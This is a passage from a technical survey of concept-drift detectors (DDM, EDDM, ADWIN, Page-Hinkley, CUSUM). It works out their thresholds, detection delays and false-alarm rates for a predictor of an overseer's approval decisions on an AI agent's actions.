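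The Menelaus code also has a more serious fault. It should keep a running sum of squared deviations to update the standard deviation, but it overwrites that sum with the standard deviation at every error, so the result depends mostly on the latest gap. Suppose the mean gap is 10 after 99 errors and the next gap is 40. The code's version of *g* + 2*σ* jumps to about 16.3. If the following gap is an ordinary 10, the value falls 35% to 10.6 and the program reports drift. At a 10% error rate, gaps of 40 or more occur about once in 61 errors. A trial run on simulated streams with a constant error rate would quickly expose this kind of fault.

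### Evidence on gradual change

The original experiments provide little evidence of how soon EDDM detects a change. Pesaranghader (2018) lists the paper by Baena-García and colleagues, and the one that introduced DDM, among those that evaluated their methods by the accuracy of the resulting classifier.

Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for changes that happen at a moderate pace, but warn that it is sensitive to noise. They tested EDDM and four other detectors on artificial streams of 40,000 examples. In the gradual streams, the correct rule changed three times, and each transition lasted 1,000 examples. When a detector signalled drift, they retrained the model on recent examples. They scored each combination of detector and model by AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree designed for streams, EDDM and Ross and colleagues'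 detector tied for first place on the gradual streams. With naive Bayes, a simpler model, all five detectors performed about equally well.

This is a respectable result for EDDM, but it doesn't test the claim that EDDM improves on DDM, because DDM wasn't among the five. The streams also contained no noise. A model that has learned a noise-free rule makes few errors, so the gaps between errors are long until the rule changes and then shorten sharply. A model predicting someone who answers the same question differently from week to week makes errors even when it has learned that person's standards well, so the gaps are short and irregular from the start.

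## ADWIN: comparing older and newer parts of an adjustable window

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent labels and compares the error rates of the older and newer ones. If the rates differ too much, it drops the oldest labels, which counts as an alarm. Otherwise the window keeps growing. In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) wanted users not to have to guess in advance how quickly their data would change. Choosing a fixed window length requires that guess, because a short window gives a noisy average and a long one fills up with outdated labels.

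ADWIN suits a frozen approval predictor better than DDM in one respect, because it doesn't assume that the error rate will fall over time. It also tests for both rises and falls in the error rate. A fall can matter because an overseer who starts approving everything without much thought will agree more often with a predictor that mostly answers "approve".

### The algorithm

After each audited label, ADWIN does the following:

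1. It adds the label to the window.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compares the error rates of the two parts.
3. If the difference at any split exceeds a threshold, it drops labels from the old end and tests again, until no split exceeds the threshold.

The threshold depends on how many labels are in each part, because a small part gives an unreliable error rate. Let *n*₀ be the number of older labels, *n*₁ the number of newer ones and *n* their total. The user chooses δ, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how cautious the detector is. Bifet and Gavaldà give two versions of the threshold. The rigorous one is

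ε = sqrt(½ × (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × ln(4*n*/δ))

It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. The other version, which they recommend in practice, assumes that averages roughly follow a normal curve:

ε = sqrt(2σ² × (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × *L*) + ⅔ × (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × *L*, where *L* = ln(2 ln *n*/δ)

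Here σ² is the variance of the labels in the window, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for an error rate *p*. The second term matters mainly when one part is small and the normal curve fits badly. It serves the same purpose as DDM's 30-label minimum.

### The running example

The library Menelaus sets δ to 0.002 by default. With that value, and with errors arriving exactly at their average rates, the split that matters in the running example is at label 1,000. The older part has an error rate of 10% and the newer part 20%, so the difference is 10 percentage points from the first new labels. ADWIN can't detect the change until the newer part has grown enough for the threshold to fall to 10 points.

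| Labels since the change | Hoeffding threshold | Normal-approximation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 140 (7 days) | 24.4 points | 16.8 points |
| 300 (15 days) | 17.9 points | 11.7 points |
| 449 (22 days) | 15.5 points | 10.0 points (alarm) |
| 4,206 (210 days) | 10.0 points (alarm) | already reached |

The approximate version therefore takes about three weeks (449 labels) to raise an alarm and the rigorous one seven months, compared with 12 days (239 labels) for DDM. The figure of 449 labels is only a rough guide to a single run. The threshold is falling slowly by then, so modest chance variation could easily move the alarm 200 labels earlier or 300 later.

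Two differences between the formulas explain most of the gap. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, so it allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, while the variance in the running example is about 0.11. The rigorous version also divides δ by the number of labels in the window, to correct for testing many splits, while the approximate version divides it by the logarithm of that number. Each difference roughly doubles the square of the threshold.

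The rest of the ninefold increase in delay is due to the short history. With only 1,000 old labels, the Hoeffding threshold would be 9 points even if the new error rate were known perfectly, just below the 10-point difference. If the change came after fewer than about 920 labels, the rigorous version would never raise an alarm on the expected path.

*Dealing with Change*, a chapter of a textbook on data streams, calls Hoeffding's bound loose and says that other statistical tests react faster for the same false-alarm rate. The Menelaus software uses the normal approximation unless the user asks for a "conservative" bound, which a comment in the code associates with "totally rigorous performance guarantees". But that option divides δ by the logarithm of the window length instead of the length itself, so it doesn't carry the same guarantee as the rigorous formula. It would raise the alarm after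 about 928 labels, while the rigorous formula requires 4,206.

### Why a long quiet history helps

A longer history makes DDM and EDDM slower. It makes ADWIN faster, because the new labels form their own part of the window and the extra old labels only make the older part's error rate more precise:

| Quiet labels before the change | ADWIN, Hoeffding | ADWIN, normal approximation | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
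| 1,000 (50 days) | 4,206 labels | 449 labels | 239 labels |
| 4,000 (200 days) | 1,009 labels | 302 labels | 422 labels |
| 10,000 (500 days) | 923 labels | 285 labels | 641 labels |

The approximate version overtakes DDM after about 2,300 quiet labels, or nearly four months. Beyond 10,000, more quiet labels help little because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the new labels.

This advantage doesn't extend to small changes. If the error rate stays at 10% for 10,000 labels and then rises to only 12%, ADWIN needs about 10,400 more labels to raise an alarm, while DDM needs about 4,800. If the same rise comes after 1,000 labels, neither detector raises an alarm on the expected path. ADWIN requires stronger evidence than DDM. In the running example, it raises an alarm at a difference of about five standard errors, while DDM does so at a rise of about two.

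### Buckets, and what remains after an alarm

A window of 1,449 labels can be split in 1,448 places. Testing all of them after every label would be slow on a stream of millions, so Bifet and Gavaldà developed a faster version that stores totals for groups of labels, called buckets. Each new label gets its own bucket. The program keeps up to five buckets of each size, and when a sixth appears, it merges the two oldest of that size into one twice as large. The 1,449 labels then fit into 38 buckets, ranging from single recent labels to one bucket with the 256 oldest. ADWIN tests only the boundaries between buckets, which are close together for recent labels and far apart for old ones.

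An overseer who supplies 20 labels a day produces 7,300 a year, and any computer can store those and test every split without buckets. Standard libraries use the buckets anyway, and they also save computation by testing only at intervals. Menelaus, for example, tests once every 32 labels. *Dealing with Change* accepts this practice but warns that it can delay detection of a sudden change by the length of the interval.

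Both shortcuts delay the alarm in the running example. The bucket boundary closest to the change is at label 1,024, so the older part includes 24 labels from after the change, which slightly reduces the difference between the two parts. With Menelaus's default settings, the alarm comes at label 1,536, 536 labels or 27 days after the change.

The remaining window still mixes labels from the old and new standards. Menelaus drops the oldest bucket, with 256 labels, and tests again. The older part is now smaller and its error rate less certain, so the difference no longer exceeds the threshold and the program stops dropping buckets. Of the 1,280 labels left, 744 are from before the change, and the window's average error rate is 14.2%, well below the true rate of 20%. As more labels arrive, ADWIN will drop more old buckets and raise more alarms for the same change.

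The recommended retraining data in Menelaus is the remaining window, so an approval predictor retrained on it would learn from more outdated decisions than current ones. The split that caused the alarm, at label 1,024, is a much better estimate of when the overseer changed. The algorithm in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Fouché and Honda, 2021) avoids this problem by discarding the whole window after an alarm, but this also loses the useful recent labels.

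### What the theorem guarantees

Bifet and Gavaldà proved two statements about the rigorous version, both about a single step:

- **False positives.** If the error probability has not changed within the window, the probability that ADWIN drops labels at this step is at most δ.
- **False negatives.** If the true error rates of the two parts at some split differ by more than twice the threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN drops the whole older part, and possibly more.

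The first statement holds because the threshold is high enough that each split exceeds it by chance with probability at most δ/*n*. There are fewer than *n* splits, so the probability that any of them exceeds it by chance is at most δ.

The second statement requires a lot of data. With 1,000 quiet labels, twice the Hoeffding threshold is always more than 17 points, so the theorem never guarantees that ADWIN will detect a rise of 10 points. With 10,000 quiet labels, it guarantees detection only once about 5,260 new labels have arrived, which takes almost nine months. The earlier figures suggest that ADWIN will usually detect the change long before then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

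Komiyama and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which treats the window's length as fixed even though it depends on the data. A chance cluster of errors may have caused an earlier cut, so the labels that survived that cut are no longer a random sample. Their repair bounds the error of every possible window in the stream at once. A stream of *T* labels has at most *T*² such windows, and setting δ to 1/*T*³ keeps the probability of any false cut during the whole stream at or below 2/*T*.

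For a year of audits, *T* is 7,300, and this probability is about 0.03%. That is a strong guarantee, but the detector would miss even large changes in the error rate. Komiyama and colleagues use a slightly different threshold, which adds together a separate margin for each part of the window. With 1,000 quiet labels, the older part's margin alone is more than 11 percentage points, so their version could not detect a doubling of the error rate from 10% to 20%.

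All these results also assume independent errors, so clustered errors would cause extra false alarms, as with DDM.

### How often it raises a false alarm

A δ of 0.002 limits the risk of a false alarm to 0.2% at each step, not over the life of the predictor. If ADWIN runs its test after each of the 7,300 labels in a year, the theorem allows up to about 15 false alarms. Menelaus's documentation describes δ as the maximum probability that ADWIN "will incorrectly detect drift", without saying that this applies to each step. Farran criticizes ADWIN's guarantee because it covers only one window, while the number of tests grows with the stream.

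ADWIN's actual false-alarm rate is much lower than the theorem's limit. Bifet and Gavaldà ran it on streams of 100,000 random bits, each with a constant 10% probability of being 1. With δ set to 0.05, it raised false alarms at a rate of 0.0001 per step, which is 1/500 of the limit. At 20 labels a day, this rate would mean about one false alarm every 500 days.

An overseer could reasonably accept that many and so use a larger δ than the default. With δ at 0.05 and the normal approximation, ADWIN's delay in the running example falls from 449 labels to about 229, or 11 days, slightly shorter than DDM's.

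The crude rule of 20 errors in a block of 100 labels still does better, with a delay of about 185 labels and far fewer false alarms. But whoever set that limit knew that the predictor's normal error rate was 10% and wanted to detect a doubling. ADWIN has to estimate the error rates before and after a change from the stream, and the change can be of any size and start at any time. *Dealing with Change* therefore recommends ADWIN when the user doesn't know the scale of the change and this might cause problems. An overseer with a well-tested frozen predictor does know at least the normal error rate, though.

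False-alarm rates also vary a good deal between tests. Farran found that ADWIN at its library defaults raised a false alarm in 0.9% of streams during 2,500 samples without drift, but those streams contained errors in predicted numbers instead of 0s and 1s. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranks ADWIN among the fastest detectors but finds it more prone to false positives than DDM. Oda found that ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one family of artificial streams.

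### The comparison with DDM

Comparing two detectors at their default settings is unfair if one of them raises more false alarms. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore adjusted δ until ADWIN's rate of false positives matched DDM's. They then tested both on streams of different lengths. The probability of a 1 was constant until the last 1,000 bits, when it began to rise steadily. With a rise of 0.0002 per bit, the detectors caught these shares of the changes:

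| Length of stream | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bits | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 100,000 bits | 7% | 89% |

DDM did slightly better on the short streams and failed almost completely on the long ones, although the change was identical. By the end of either stream, the rise has produced about 100 extra 1s. In a record of 2,000 bits, these raise the running average by 5 percentage points from 20%. That is more than five standard errors, and DDM signals drift at about two. In a record of 100,000 bits, the same 100 extra 1s raise the average by 0.1 points, which is less than one standard error, so DDM can reach its drift level only if random variation also raises the average.

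ADWIN can compare the last few hundred bits with everything before them, so a long stream doesn't dilute the extra 1s. Its detection rate still fell somewhat, probably in part because its threshold rises slightly as the window grows. On the short streams, testing many splits helped little because the bits after the change already made up half the record. It also requires a higher threshold to prevent false alarms, which may explain DDM's small lead there.

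A new approval predictor's error stream is at first like the short streams. At 20 labels a day, it would take more than 13 years to become as long as the long ones, so the 93% failure rate exaggerates DDM's weakness for this use. But the delays after 4,000 and 10,000 quiet labels show that the underlying problem appears much sooner.

### Abrupt and gradual change

Bifet and Gavaldà also worked out how ADWIN's delay depends on the size and speed of a change after a long quiet period. For an abrupt change, suppose the error rate moves from *p* to *p* + Δ. After *n*₁ new labels, the threshold is roughly proportional to sqrt(*p* ln(1/δ)/*n*₁). Setting this equal to Δ gives

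delay ∝ *p* ln(1/δ)/Δ²

A change half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect.

In a gradual change, the error rate rises by a small amount α with each label. After *n*₁ labels it has risen by α*n*₁, but the average over those labels has risen by only half as much. Setting α*n*₁/2 equal to the same threshold gives

delay ∝ (*p* ln(1/δ)/α²)^(1/3)

The delay is thus proportional to α^(−2/3). If an overseer's standards drift ten times more slowly, ADWIN needs about 4.6 times as many labels to detect the change. At detection, the error rate has risen about 46% as much as it would have at detection under the faster drift. A slower drift therefore goes undetected for longer but causes fewer extra errors per decision before the alarm.

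While the drift continues, the window stays at about this length. Bifet and Gavaldà showed that no fixed window could do much better at estimating the current error rate, even if the user knew α in advance. Komiyama and colleagues later proved a matching result with their corrected analysis. The window tends to grow to a length proportional to α^(−2/3), and the error of its average is then proportional to α^(1/3).

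They also proved that after abrupt changes, ADWIN's total estimation error is close to the best possible, whatever the size of the changes. A change too small to detect distorts the average very little. But these results are about growth rates and leave out constant factors, which matter at 20 labels a day. Just before the alarm in the running example, the predictor has been wrong on 20% of labels for three weeks, but the window's average is only 13.1%.

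The scaling law for gradual change assumes a long history, and ADWIN is slower to detect such change without one. If the error rate holds at 10% for 1,000 labels and then climbs evenly to 20% over the next 1,000, the approximate version with δ at 0.002 raises the alarm about 1,260 labels, or 63 days, after the climb begins, which is 13 days after it ends. DDM takes about 890 labels and EDDM about 645. With 10,000 stable labels before the climb, ADWIN's delay falls to about 960 labels, while DDM's grows to about 1,180.

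## Page-Hinkley: adding up deviations from the average

The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running total, rather than searching the record for the point where the error rate changed, as ADWIN does. For each label, the total rises if the model's error is above the average so far and falls if it is below. The test raises an alarm when the total climbs a set distance above its lowest point. One bad day raises the total only slightly, but a lasting rise in the error rate keeps pushing it up.

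The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954 for factory inspection, and David Hinkley studied it further in 1971. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, note that quality-control engineers call it a cumulative sum or CUSUM chart and rarely cite Hinkley. The name "Page-Hinkley" is common only among people who work on concept drift.

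### The algorithm

Let *x*ₜ be 1 if the predictor is wrong on label *t* and 0 if it is right, and let *x̄*ₜ be the share of errors among the first *t* labels. As *NOMAD* (2025) defines the test, it keeps the sum

*m*_T = Σ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*ₜ − δ), for *t* from 1 to *T*

together with the lowest value *M*_T that this sum has reached so far. It raises an alarm when

*m*_T − *M*_T > λ

The slack δ makes the sum fall slowly while the error rate is stable, so the test ignores any rise in the error rate smaller than δ. The threshold λ sets how much evidence an alarm requires. If the running error rate is 10% and δ is 0.005, each error adds 0.895 to the sum and each correct prediction subtracts 0.105.

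Franck and colleagues point out that the same test can be written with a score that never goes below zero. After each label, the score becomes

*U*ₜ = max(0, *U*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *x̄*ₜ − δ)

and the alarm comes when *U* exceeds λ. This version needs no record of the minimum, because *U* is the height of the sum above it. A second score with the signs reversed detects falls, as in *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026). The labels also don't have to be 0s and 1s. They could be the gaps between a language-model judge's scores and a human's.

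The most common default settings are those of *PageHinkley* in CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams: δ = 0.005, λ = 50, no alarm before 30 labels, and a "forgetting factor" of 0.9999. Haug (2022), in *module change_detection.tornado.page_hinkley*, lists the same four values. Menelaus instead sets δ to 0.01 and λ to 20, and ADAMS, a data-processing program from the University of Waikato, sets δ to 0.05 and λ to 4. If a predictor has been wrong 10% of the time, five errors in a row would set off an alarm with the ADAMS values, but it would take more than 55 with CapyMOA's.

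### The running example

Suppose again that errors arrive exactly at their average rates. The sum falls by 0.005 with each label until label 1,000, where it reaches its minimum. The new errors then push it up, but they also raise the running average from which the test measures them. Let *n* be the number of quiet labels and Δ the rise in the error rate. After *m* new labels the running average has covered a fraction *m*/(*n* + *m*) of the rise, so the next label adds about Δ*n*/(*n* + *m*) − δ to the sum. Adding up these amounts gives the height above the minimum:

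height = Δ*n* × ln((*n* + *m*)/*n*) − δ*m*

With *n* = 1,000, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.005, the height reaches 50 after about 710 labels, or 35 days. DDM detects the same change after 239 labels and ADWIN after 449.

With a shorter history the alarm may never come. The height stops growing when the running average is within δ of the new error rate, which happens after *n*(Δ/δ − 1) labels. At that point it is

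peak height = *n* × (Δ ln(Δ/δ) − Δ + δ)

which is about 0.205*n* for this change. If the overseer's standards change after only 200 labels, the height peaks near 41 after 3,800 more labels and then declines. The predictor goes on making twice as many errors as before, but the running average has absorbed the change. The expected path reaches 50 only if at least 245 quiet labels came first, a little over 12 days' worth.

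The same limit applies to small changes. When the error rate goes from 10% to 12% after 1,000 quiet labels, the height peaks at 12.7. After 10,000 quiet labels, it reaches 50 about 4,300 labels after the change, while DDM takes 4,800 labels to raise an alarm and ADWIN takes 10,400. If the error rate stays at 10% for 1,000 labels and then climbs evenly to 20% over the next 1,000, Page-Hinkley with default settings raises the alarm about 1,220 labels after the climb begins. That is close to ADWIN's delay and much longer than DDM's and EDDM's.

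### What the forgetting factor does

Franck and colleagues found the role of the forgetting factor unclear in the literature on drift. In the datadriftR package, the factor α multiplies the previous score (*R/PageHinkley.R*). The running average still gives every label equal weight, although the factor's name suggests that it keeps the average up to date.

*U*ₜ = max(0, α*U*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *x̄*ₜ − δ)

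An α of 0.9999 removes 0.01% of the score at every label. When the score is near 50, that is 0.005 per label, as much as the slack. In the running example, the factor lengthens the delay from about 710 to 750 labels, and after only 200 quiet labels it lowers the peak from 41 to about 33. It does not reduce the weight of old labels in the average. Setting α to 1 recovers the classical test.

The same code clears the average and the score after an alarm, so if nobody retrains the predictor, the higher error rate becomes the new baseline, as with EDDM.

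### How often it raises a false alarm

While the error rate stays at 10%, the sum is a random walk. Its steps average −δ and have a standard deviation σ of sqrt(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. A false alarm requires the walk to climb λ above its lowest point against this slow downward drift. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average time this takes. In the present notation it is

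average run length ≈ (*e*^*y* − *y* − 1) × σ²/(2δ²), where *y* = 2δ(λ + 1.166σ)/σ²

The term 1.166σ accounts for the walk moving in jumps and usually overshooting the threshold. With the default λ of 50, *y* is 5.59 and the average run length is about 470,000 labels. An overseer who supplies 20 labels a day would wait 65 years on average for a false alarm. The default might suit a website with a million clicks a day, but here it gives more protection against false alarms than anyone needs and causes a five-week delay.

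Because λ is in the exponent, lowering it reduces the average run length much faster than it reduces the delay:

| λ | Average run length | Delay after 200 quiet labels | Delay after 1,000 | Delay after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 470,000 labels (65 years) | no alarm | 709 labels | 541 labels |
| 25 | about 23,000 labels (3 years) | 614 labels | 304 labels | 267 labels |
| 15 | about 5,000 labels (8 months) | 251 labels | 172 labels | 159 labels |

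At λ = 15, the test detects the change in the running example in about nine days, faster than DDM, EDDM or ADWIN at their usual settings. It also works with a short history, and it detects the gradual climb after about 650 labels, as quickly as EDDM. It can still miss a rise to 12% that follows 1,000 stable labels, because the score of 12.7 is below 15, though chance variation would often raise it above that threshold.

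These figures are approximate. Siegmund's formula treats the steps as normally distributed, but errors produce rarer and larger steps than correct predictions do, which lowers the run length at λ = 50 by about a tenth. The formula also omits the forgetting factor, which would raise that run length to a few million labels but matters little at λ = 15. Using a running average in place of the true error rate does limited harm, because deviations from a running average are still uncorrelated and have almost the same variance. Clustered errors are a bigger problem, as they are for the other detectors.

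The delays in the table assume that the score is at zero when the overseer's standards change, but it is usually higher. With λ at 15, random variation keeps the score about 4.5 above zero on average, so a typical alarm comes after about 120 labels instead of 172.

A safer way to choose λ is to run the test on data known to contain no change. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) did this for a system that forecasts interference, setting δ to 0.3 and λ to 10 on 20 stationary recordings so that Page-Hinkley raised no more false alarms than the competing detector. In one scenario, Page-Hinkley then took 572 samples on average to detect a change, while the other detector took 462. The difference stopped mattering once the system reorganised its old data after an alarm instead of discarding them. For an approval predictor, λ could be chosen using simulated streams, as with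 DDM. Drawing whole days at random from a long stretch of real audits with no apparent change would also preserve any clustering within a day.

### CUSUM, when both error rates are known

According to Franck and colleagues, quality-control engineers compare each measurement with a target or with a level estimated from preliminary data. They seldom use a running average. They set the slack to half the smallest shift they want to detect quickly, and choose the threshold to give an acceptable average run length. By that rule, the default slack (δ = 0.005) suits a rise of one percentage point, while a rise from 10% to 20% calls for a slack of about 0.05.

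A frozen approval predictor fits this approach well, since its normal error rate can be measured before it goes into use. If the overseer also decides which higher rate would count as a problem, the CUSUM test can weigh each label by how much better the higher rate explains it. For a normal rate *p*₀ and a higher rate *p*₁, the weights are log-likelihood ratios:

- wrong prediction: ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) = ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693
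- right prediction: ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) = ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118

The test adds these weights to a score, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *b*.

One weight is almost exactly six times the other, so an overseer could keep the score on paper by adding 6 for every wrong prediction, subtracting 1 for every right one, never going below 0, and stopping at 44. Mousavi and Reynolds describe this kind of rounding in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*. It changes *p*₁ slightly, here from 20% to 19.4%, and leaves only 44 possible scores before an alarm. A Markov chain, which is a table of the probabilities of moving from each score to the next, then gives the exact average run length and delay.

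This rule has an average run length of about 4,800 labels, or eight months. If its score is at zero when the error rate rises to 20%, it takes an average of about 95 labels, just under five days, to detect the change. The crude rule of 17 errors in a block of 100 has nearly the same run length and takes about 124 labels. Page-Hinkley with λ at 15 takes about 170 from its lowest point. The paper rule is also a Page-Hinkley test, with the average fixed at 10%, a slack of 0.043 and a threshold of about 6.3. Its advantage is that the normal error rate and the size of the change to look for are set in advance.

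### Why no detector can do much better

A detector that is fast for one history may be slow for another, so a claim that a test is optimal needs a standard of comparison. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes the standard that Gary Lorden introduced in 1971. Under it, the best detector is the one with the smallest worst-case average delay among all detectors whose average run length is at least some chosen number. The worst case is taken over every possible time of change and every possible record before it. For CUSUM, the worst record leaves the score at zero.

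Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal at any average run length, provided that the threshold gives that run length. The paper rule's 95 labels are therefore close to the shortest worst-case delay possible for any detector that receives only the error stream and raises one false alarm per 4,800 labels.

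The optimality depends on using the right weights. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) stresses that these theorems concern the exact likelihood ratio, which here requires the true error rates before and after the change. If the error rate rises to 12% instead of 20%, the paper rule takes about 1,080 labels to respond, and a CUSUM designed for a smaller change would be faster.

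### The formula for the delay

The weights explain the formula that Xie and colleagues give for the shortest average delay, ln(average run length)/*D*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D* is the average weight of a label after the change, which is 0.044 in the running example (0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118). A score that gains an average of *D* per label reaches a threshold *b* after about *b*/*D* labels.

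*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) relates the threshold to the average run length. While nothing has changed, the score repeatedly rises from zero and falls back, and each time the probability that it reaches *b* before returning is at most *e*^(−*b*). A false alarm therefore takes at least *e*^*b* of these excursions on average, and each lasts at least one label. A threshold of ln(average run length) is thus high enough, and dividing it by *D* gives the formula for the delay. For one false alarm per 5,000 labels, the delay is 8.52/0.044, or about 190 labels.

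That is twice the delay found by direct calculation, which is about 96 labels at this run length. The argument sets the threshold too high because most excursions last much longer than one label and the score usually overshoots its threshold. A threshold of 8.52 actually gives an average run length of about 180,000 labels, and a threshold of about 5 is enough for 5,000. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that the formula's relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(average run length). The error in labels therefore stays roughly constant. At one false alarm per 50,000 labels, the formula gives a delay of 244 labels and direct calculation gives about 147, so the gap is again a little under 100.

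A gap of 100 labels is trivial on a stream with thousands of labels an hour, but at 20 labels a day it takes five days, about as long as the whole delay. An overseer who took 190 labels as the minimum would therefore settle for a much slower detector than necessary.

### Wrong baselines, clustered errors and fresh starts

CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the estimated normal error rate. An estimate of 10% from 1,000 labels has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the true rate is 11%, the average run length of the paper rule falls from 4,800 labels to about 2,100. At 12% it is about 1,080, the same as the delay after a rise to 12%, because the rule responds identically to a bad estimate and a small change. Page-Hinkley avoids this problem because its running average moves toward the true rate, but the average also absorbs real changes. An overseer with only a few hundred labels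 could start with the running average and switch to a fixed baseline later.

Clustered errors cause false alarms in both tests. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the effect for a CUSUM that watches for a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2.5%. With independent errors, its average run length before a false alarm was 29,249 observations. A correlation of 0.05 between neighbouring observations cut this to 18,465, and a correlation of 0.10 cut it to 12,661. They developed a version that weights each error according to whether the previous observation was also an error, and it detects changes faster than the original CUSUM with a higher threshold. However, it requires an estimate of the correlation, and an overseer's record of a hundred or so errors would give only a rough one.

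Counting the labels between errors, as EDDM does, has no advantage here. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues explain in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* that a CUSUM on the gaps and one on the 0s and 1s raise an alarm at the same label if they start from equivalent scores. Some researchers had found the gap version faster because starting it at zero is equivalent to starting the other version at a higher score, which gave the gap version a head start.

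A headstart is useful after retraining, when nobody yet knows whether the new predictor has learned the new standards. Saccucci and colleagues recommend starting the score at half its threshold, which is 22 in the paper rule. If the retrained predictor is still wrong on 20% of labels, the headstart cuts the average time to an alarm from 95 labels to 58. If its error rate is back to 10%, the average time to a false alarm falls only from about 4,800 labels to about 4,550, because the score soon drifts back to zero.

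### Using the predictor's confidence

All these tests treat every error alike. Many predictors also output a probability, and a refusal assigned a very low probability is stronger evidence of change than one assigned a moderate probability. Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM that accounts for this by testing whether the predicted probabilities still match the outcomes.

Suppose the test is set to detect a doubling of the odds that the overseer refuses. If the predictor gave a file edit a 5% chance of refusal and the overseer refuses it, the score rises by 0.64. If it gave a network request a 30% chance, a refusal adds only 0.43. An approval subtracts 0.05 for the file edit and 0.26 for the network request. If the probabilities are accurate, the score tends to fall for both kinds of action. An agent's move from file edits to network requests would therefore not raise this score, although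 it could set off the ordinary CUSUM.

In their simulations, the method raised an alarm after 37 observations on average when the odds were doubled, and after 234 when the probabilities were still accurate. For an overseer who supplies 20 labels a day, 234 is far too few, because it means a false alarm about every 12 days. The simulated predictions were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an approval predictor would mostly give probabilities near one end. The method also needs accurate probabilities to begin with. Franck and colleagues show that a neural network's raw confidence scores are often inaccurate, and they used 2,500 labelled images to correct them before monitoring began. The overseer would need 125 days to supply that many labels.

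## What controlled comparisons show about false alarms and missed changes

The delays given so far for the running example were calculated. Experiments on artificial streams are a useful check, because the experimenter knows whether and when the correct answers changed. Two comparisons from 2026 had opposite results for DDM, which raised far too many false alarms in one and few in the other.

### Four detectors on streams of 20,000 labels

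Oda ran DDM, EDDM, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley at their default settings on four kinds of artificial stream, each 20,000 labels long, with ten runs of each kind. In the SEA streams, the correct label depended on a numerical threshold, which moved at label 10,000. In the STAGGER streams, a simple rule changed at the same point. In the covariate streams, only the mix of cases changed, and the remaining streams had no change. A logistic classifier made the predictions and kept learning from every label.

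| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Delay when it detected a change |
|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 100% | not given |
| DDM | 65% | 21–660 labels |
| ADWIN | 18% | 56–5,320 labels |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 90–690 labels |

These percentages appear to cover all 40 runs, most of which had only 10,000 labels before the change. On the streams with no change, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of runs.

A false-alarm rate per stream is hard to interpret without the stream's length. At 20 audited labels a day, 20,000 labels take 1,000 days to collect. If false alarms came at a steady rate, an average run length of about 12,400 labels, or 20 months, between false alarms would produce at least one in 80% of such streams. Even the CUSUM rule that an overseer could keep on paper, with its average run length of 4,800 labels, would raise a false alarm in about 98% of them.

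ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA changes, but with only ten runs, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The SEA change was also small. In a related experiment, Oda found that a model that was never retrained was right on 86.7% of SEA cases, compared with 92.3% for one retrained at the known time of the change. On STAGGER, the figures were 60.4% and 84.6%.

The learning model may also have kept ADWIN from detecting the change, since the model's extra errors fade as it adapts. For a frozen model whose error rate rose from 8% to 13% after 10,000 labels, ADWIN with δ at 0.002 would raise the alarm about 850 labels after the change if errors arrived at exactly those rates.

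### After calibration

Oda also tried to tune each detector until it raised no false alarms on stationary streams, and then tested it on new streams. No setting in the range tried eliminated false alarms for DDM or EDDM. Page-Hinkley raised none only when its threshold was so high that it missed every SEA change. ADWIN, when tuned to raise none, missed 60% of the SEA changes.

Testing on a few streams can't establish that a detector meets a target of zero false alarms. A detector that raises a false alarm on one in five stationary streams still has about an 11% chance of raising none on ten. Oda ran into this problem with another monitor, WATCH, when a setting supposedly free of false alarms raised them on two of five new stationary streams.

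*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more practical procedure for monitoring a language model over a long dialogue. The procedure uses only stationary streams to find the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of those streams with an alarm below a set limit. An overseer who calibrates on simulated streams should make them as long as the period in question, such as one year of audits.

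### Alarms when only the mix of cases changes

Even after calibration, the detectors that monitored errors raised alarms on the covariate streams, where the correct answer to every case had stayed the same. The model made more mistakes because the cases were unfamiliar. An approval predictor would also make more mistakes if its agent moved from file edits to network requests.

Treating such an alarm as a change of standards can waste labeling effort. Retraining after the covariate shift took 2,000 labels, which an overseer would need 100 days to supply, and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda acknowledges that these detectors are not presented as identifying the type of change, but retraining automatically after every alarm amounts to assuming that the standards have changed.

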